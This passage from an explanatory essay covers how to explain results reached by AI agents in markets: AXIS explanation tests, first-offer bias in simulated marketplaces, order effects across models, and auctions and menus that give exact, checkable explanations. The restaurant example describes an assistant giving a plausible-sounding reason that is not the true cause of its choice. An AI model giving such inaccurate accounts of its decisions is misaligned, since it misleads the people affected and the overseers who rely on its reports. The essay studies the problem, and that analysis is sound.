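| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The gains in correctness are probably smaller than they look. Each score is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. The AXIS figures also come from whichever round's explanation scored best on preference and correctness, while the model alone had one attempt. Without an explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56 per cent of the time and the next action 53 per cent, so DeepSeek-R1's explanations didn't help Claude.

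AXIS did badly with irrational drivers because the language models never generated a query about what would happen if a driver behaved irrationally. Similarly, Ana's parents would be unlikely to ask about a second seat at Hill.

Even a correct AXIS explanation is faithful only to the simulator. When Gyevnar and colleagues made the predictions about other cars less accurate in their 2024 tests, the causes they found hardly changed. That is encouraging, but the tests didn't show what happens if the simulator is wrong about the car whose decision needs explaining.

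In the bicycle sale, the seller's provider could rerun its own agent, but the buyer's agent might belong to another company. The provider would then need to imitate the buyer's agent, and should say that it did. After enough reruns, it might write: "We repeated the sale 100 times with your instructions and an imitation of the buyer's agent. The price was usually between $50 and $68. When your agent opened at $90, it typically got $4 more, but 20 more sales fell through." The seller would learn what usually happens, but not why she got $38.

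### Being first

Sometimes the reason for a result has little to do with what anyone offered. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistants order food or hire contractors for customers, and businesses' agents send them offers. Depending on the model and market, the assistants accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and usually ignored the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor offer it received 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

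Suppose a restaurant asks why it lost an order, and the assistant replies that the winner had every dish the customer wanted at a good price. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* suggests testing such a reason by looking for two cases with different results in which the stated reason is equally true. If the losing restaurant offered the same dishes at the same price but replied third, the assistant's reason fails the test. The restaurant may then cut its prices when it only needed a faster computer to reply sooner.

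The order of options can also affect different models in opposite ways. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that when two software tools had neutral descriptions, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek chose the first one listed in 80 to 97 per cent of trials, while Claude did so in 21 per cent. For bargaining, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) finds that a camera generally sold for more when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520, and for less when the buyer made the first offer. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the side that moved second opened with offers close to the first one.

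Going first doesn't always change the result. In *CalBench* (2026), agents that spoke first when arranging a meeting revealed more private information, but their schedules were no worse. Hoshino and colleagues randomly assigned negotiating partners in each of up to 30 rounds. An explanation of a negotiated result should at least include who made which offer and when, which requires a log.

### Giving each agent a menu

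The restaurant's problem is avoidable. In that simulation, a customer wants everything she asked for at the lowest price, so the marketplace could collect sealed offers until a deadline and have a short program choose the cheapest one that qualifies. It would then tell the losing restaurant, "You would have won with any price below $11." That is exactly true if the other offers stay the same, and anyone who has the offers can check it.

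An auction can do the same for the bicycle. Suppose three agents submit sealed bids of $70, $60 and $45 in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, here $60. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) describes this as a menu. Each bidder faces a "price to win", the highest bid by anyone else, and gets the item at that price if her own bid is higher. The agent that bid $45 faced a price to win of $70. If the bicycle was worth $45 to that agent's principal, no other bid would have brought her a better result.

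A posted price is simpler still, because each buyer can either pay it or leave. If the bicycle is already gone, the explanation is that somebody else asked first, so speed matters again.

Menus also work for some decisions without prices. Three people sharing a ride could each vote for a departure time and leave at the middle time. If the others vote for 8:00 and 8:30, the third person can get any time from 8:00 to 8:30. If she votes for 9:00, they leave at 8:30, and she can see that no other vote would have got her a later time.

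However, seeing the menu may not change how people behave. When Gonczarowski and colleagues described a vote of this kind as a menu, 80 per cent of participants' votes were straightforward, compared with 70 per cent under the usual description. For the second-price auction, the choice of description made no difference.

The auction also has a less convenient explanation for the seller, who gets $60 but would have got $69 if she had set that as her minimum price. This explanation is true, but it is also tactical advice, like telling Ben he should have listed Hill first under immediate acceptance. The winner can't tell whether the seller invented the $60 bid, so the auction needs an audit or some other way to prove that the bids are real.

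Fixed formats also rule out deals that agents could find by talking. Bansal and colleagues point out that a business may not list every version of its product online, and that agents can easily ask about the rest. In the Anthropic market, one agent offered a free day with its owner's dog, another accepted, and the two employees went through with it. An auction for listed goods could not have handled that offer. Even for an ordinary sale, a posted price of $60 would prevent a deal between a seller who wants at least $62 and a buyer who would pay $70.

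Many negotiations can't become auctions. A job offer may cover pay, hours, a start date and conditions that neither side thought of beforehand. And if there is only one employer and one applicant, no other bid can set the price.

The last step could still follow a rule. The agents could talk freely until several buyers agree on what the seller is offering, perhaps the bicycle with its tyres repaired, and then submit sealed bids. Each buyer would get an exact explanation of why she won or lost the auction, and logs and reruns would be needed only to explain the conversation before it. Being able to explain and check the result is probably worth the lost flexibility when allocating school places, but many people may prefer to let their agents haggle over a used bicycle.
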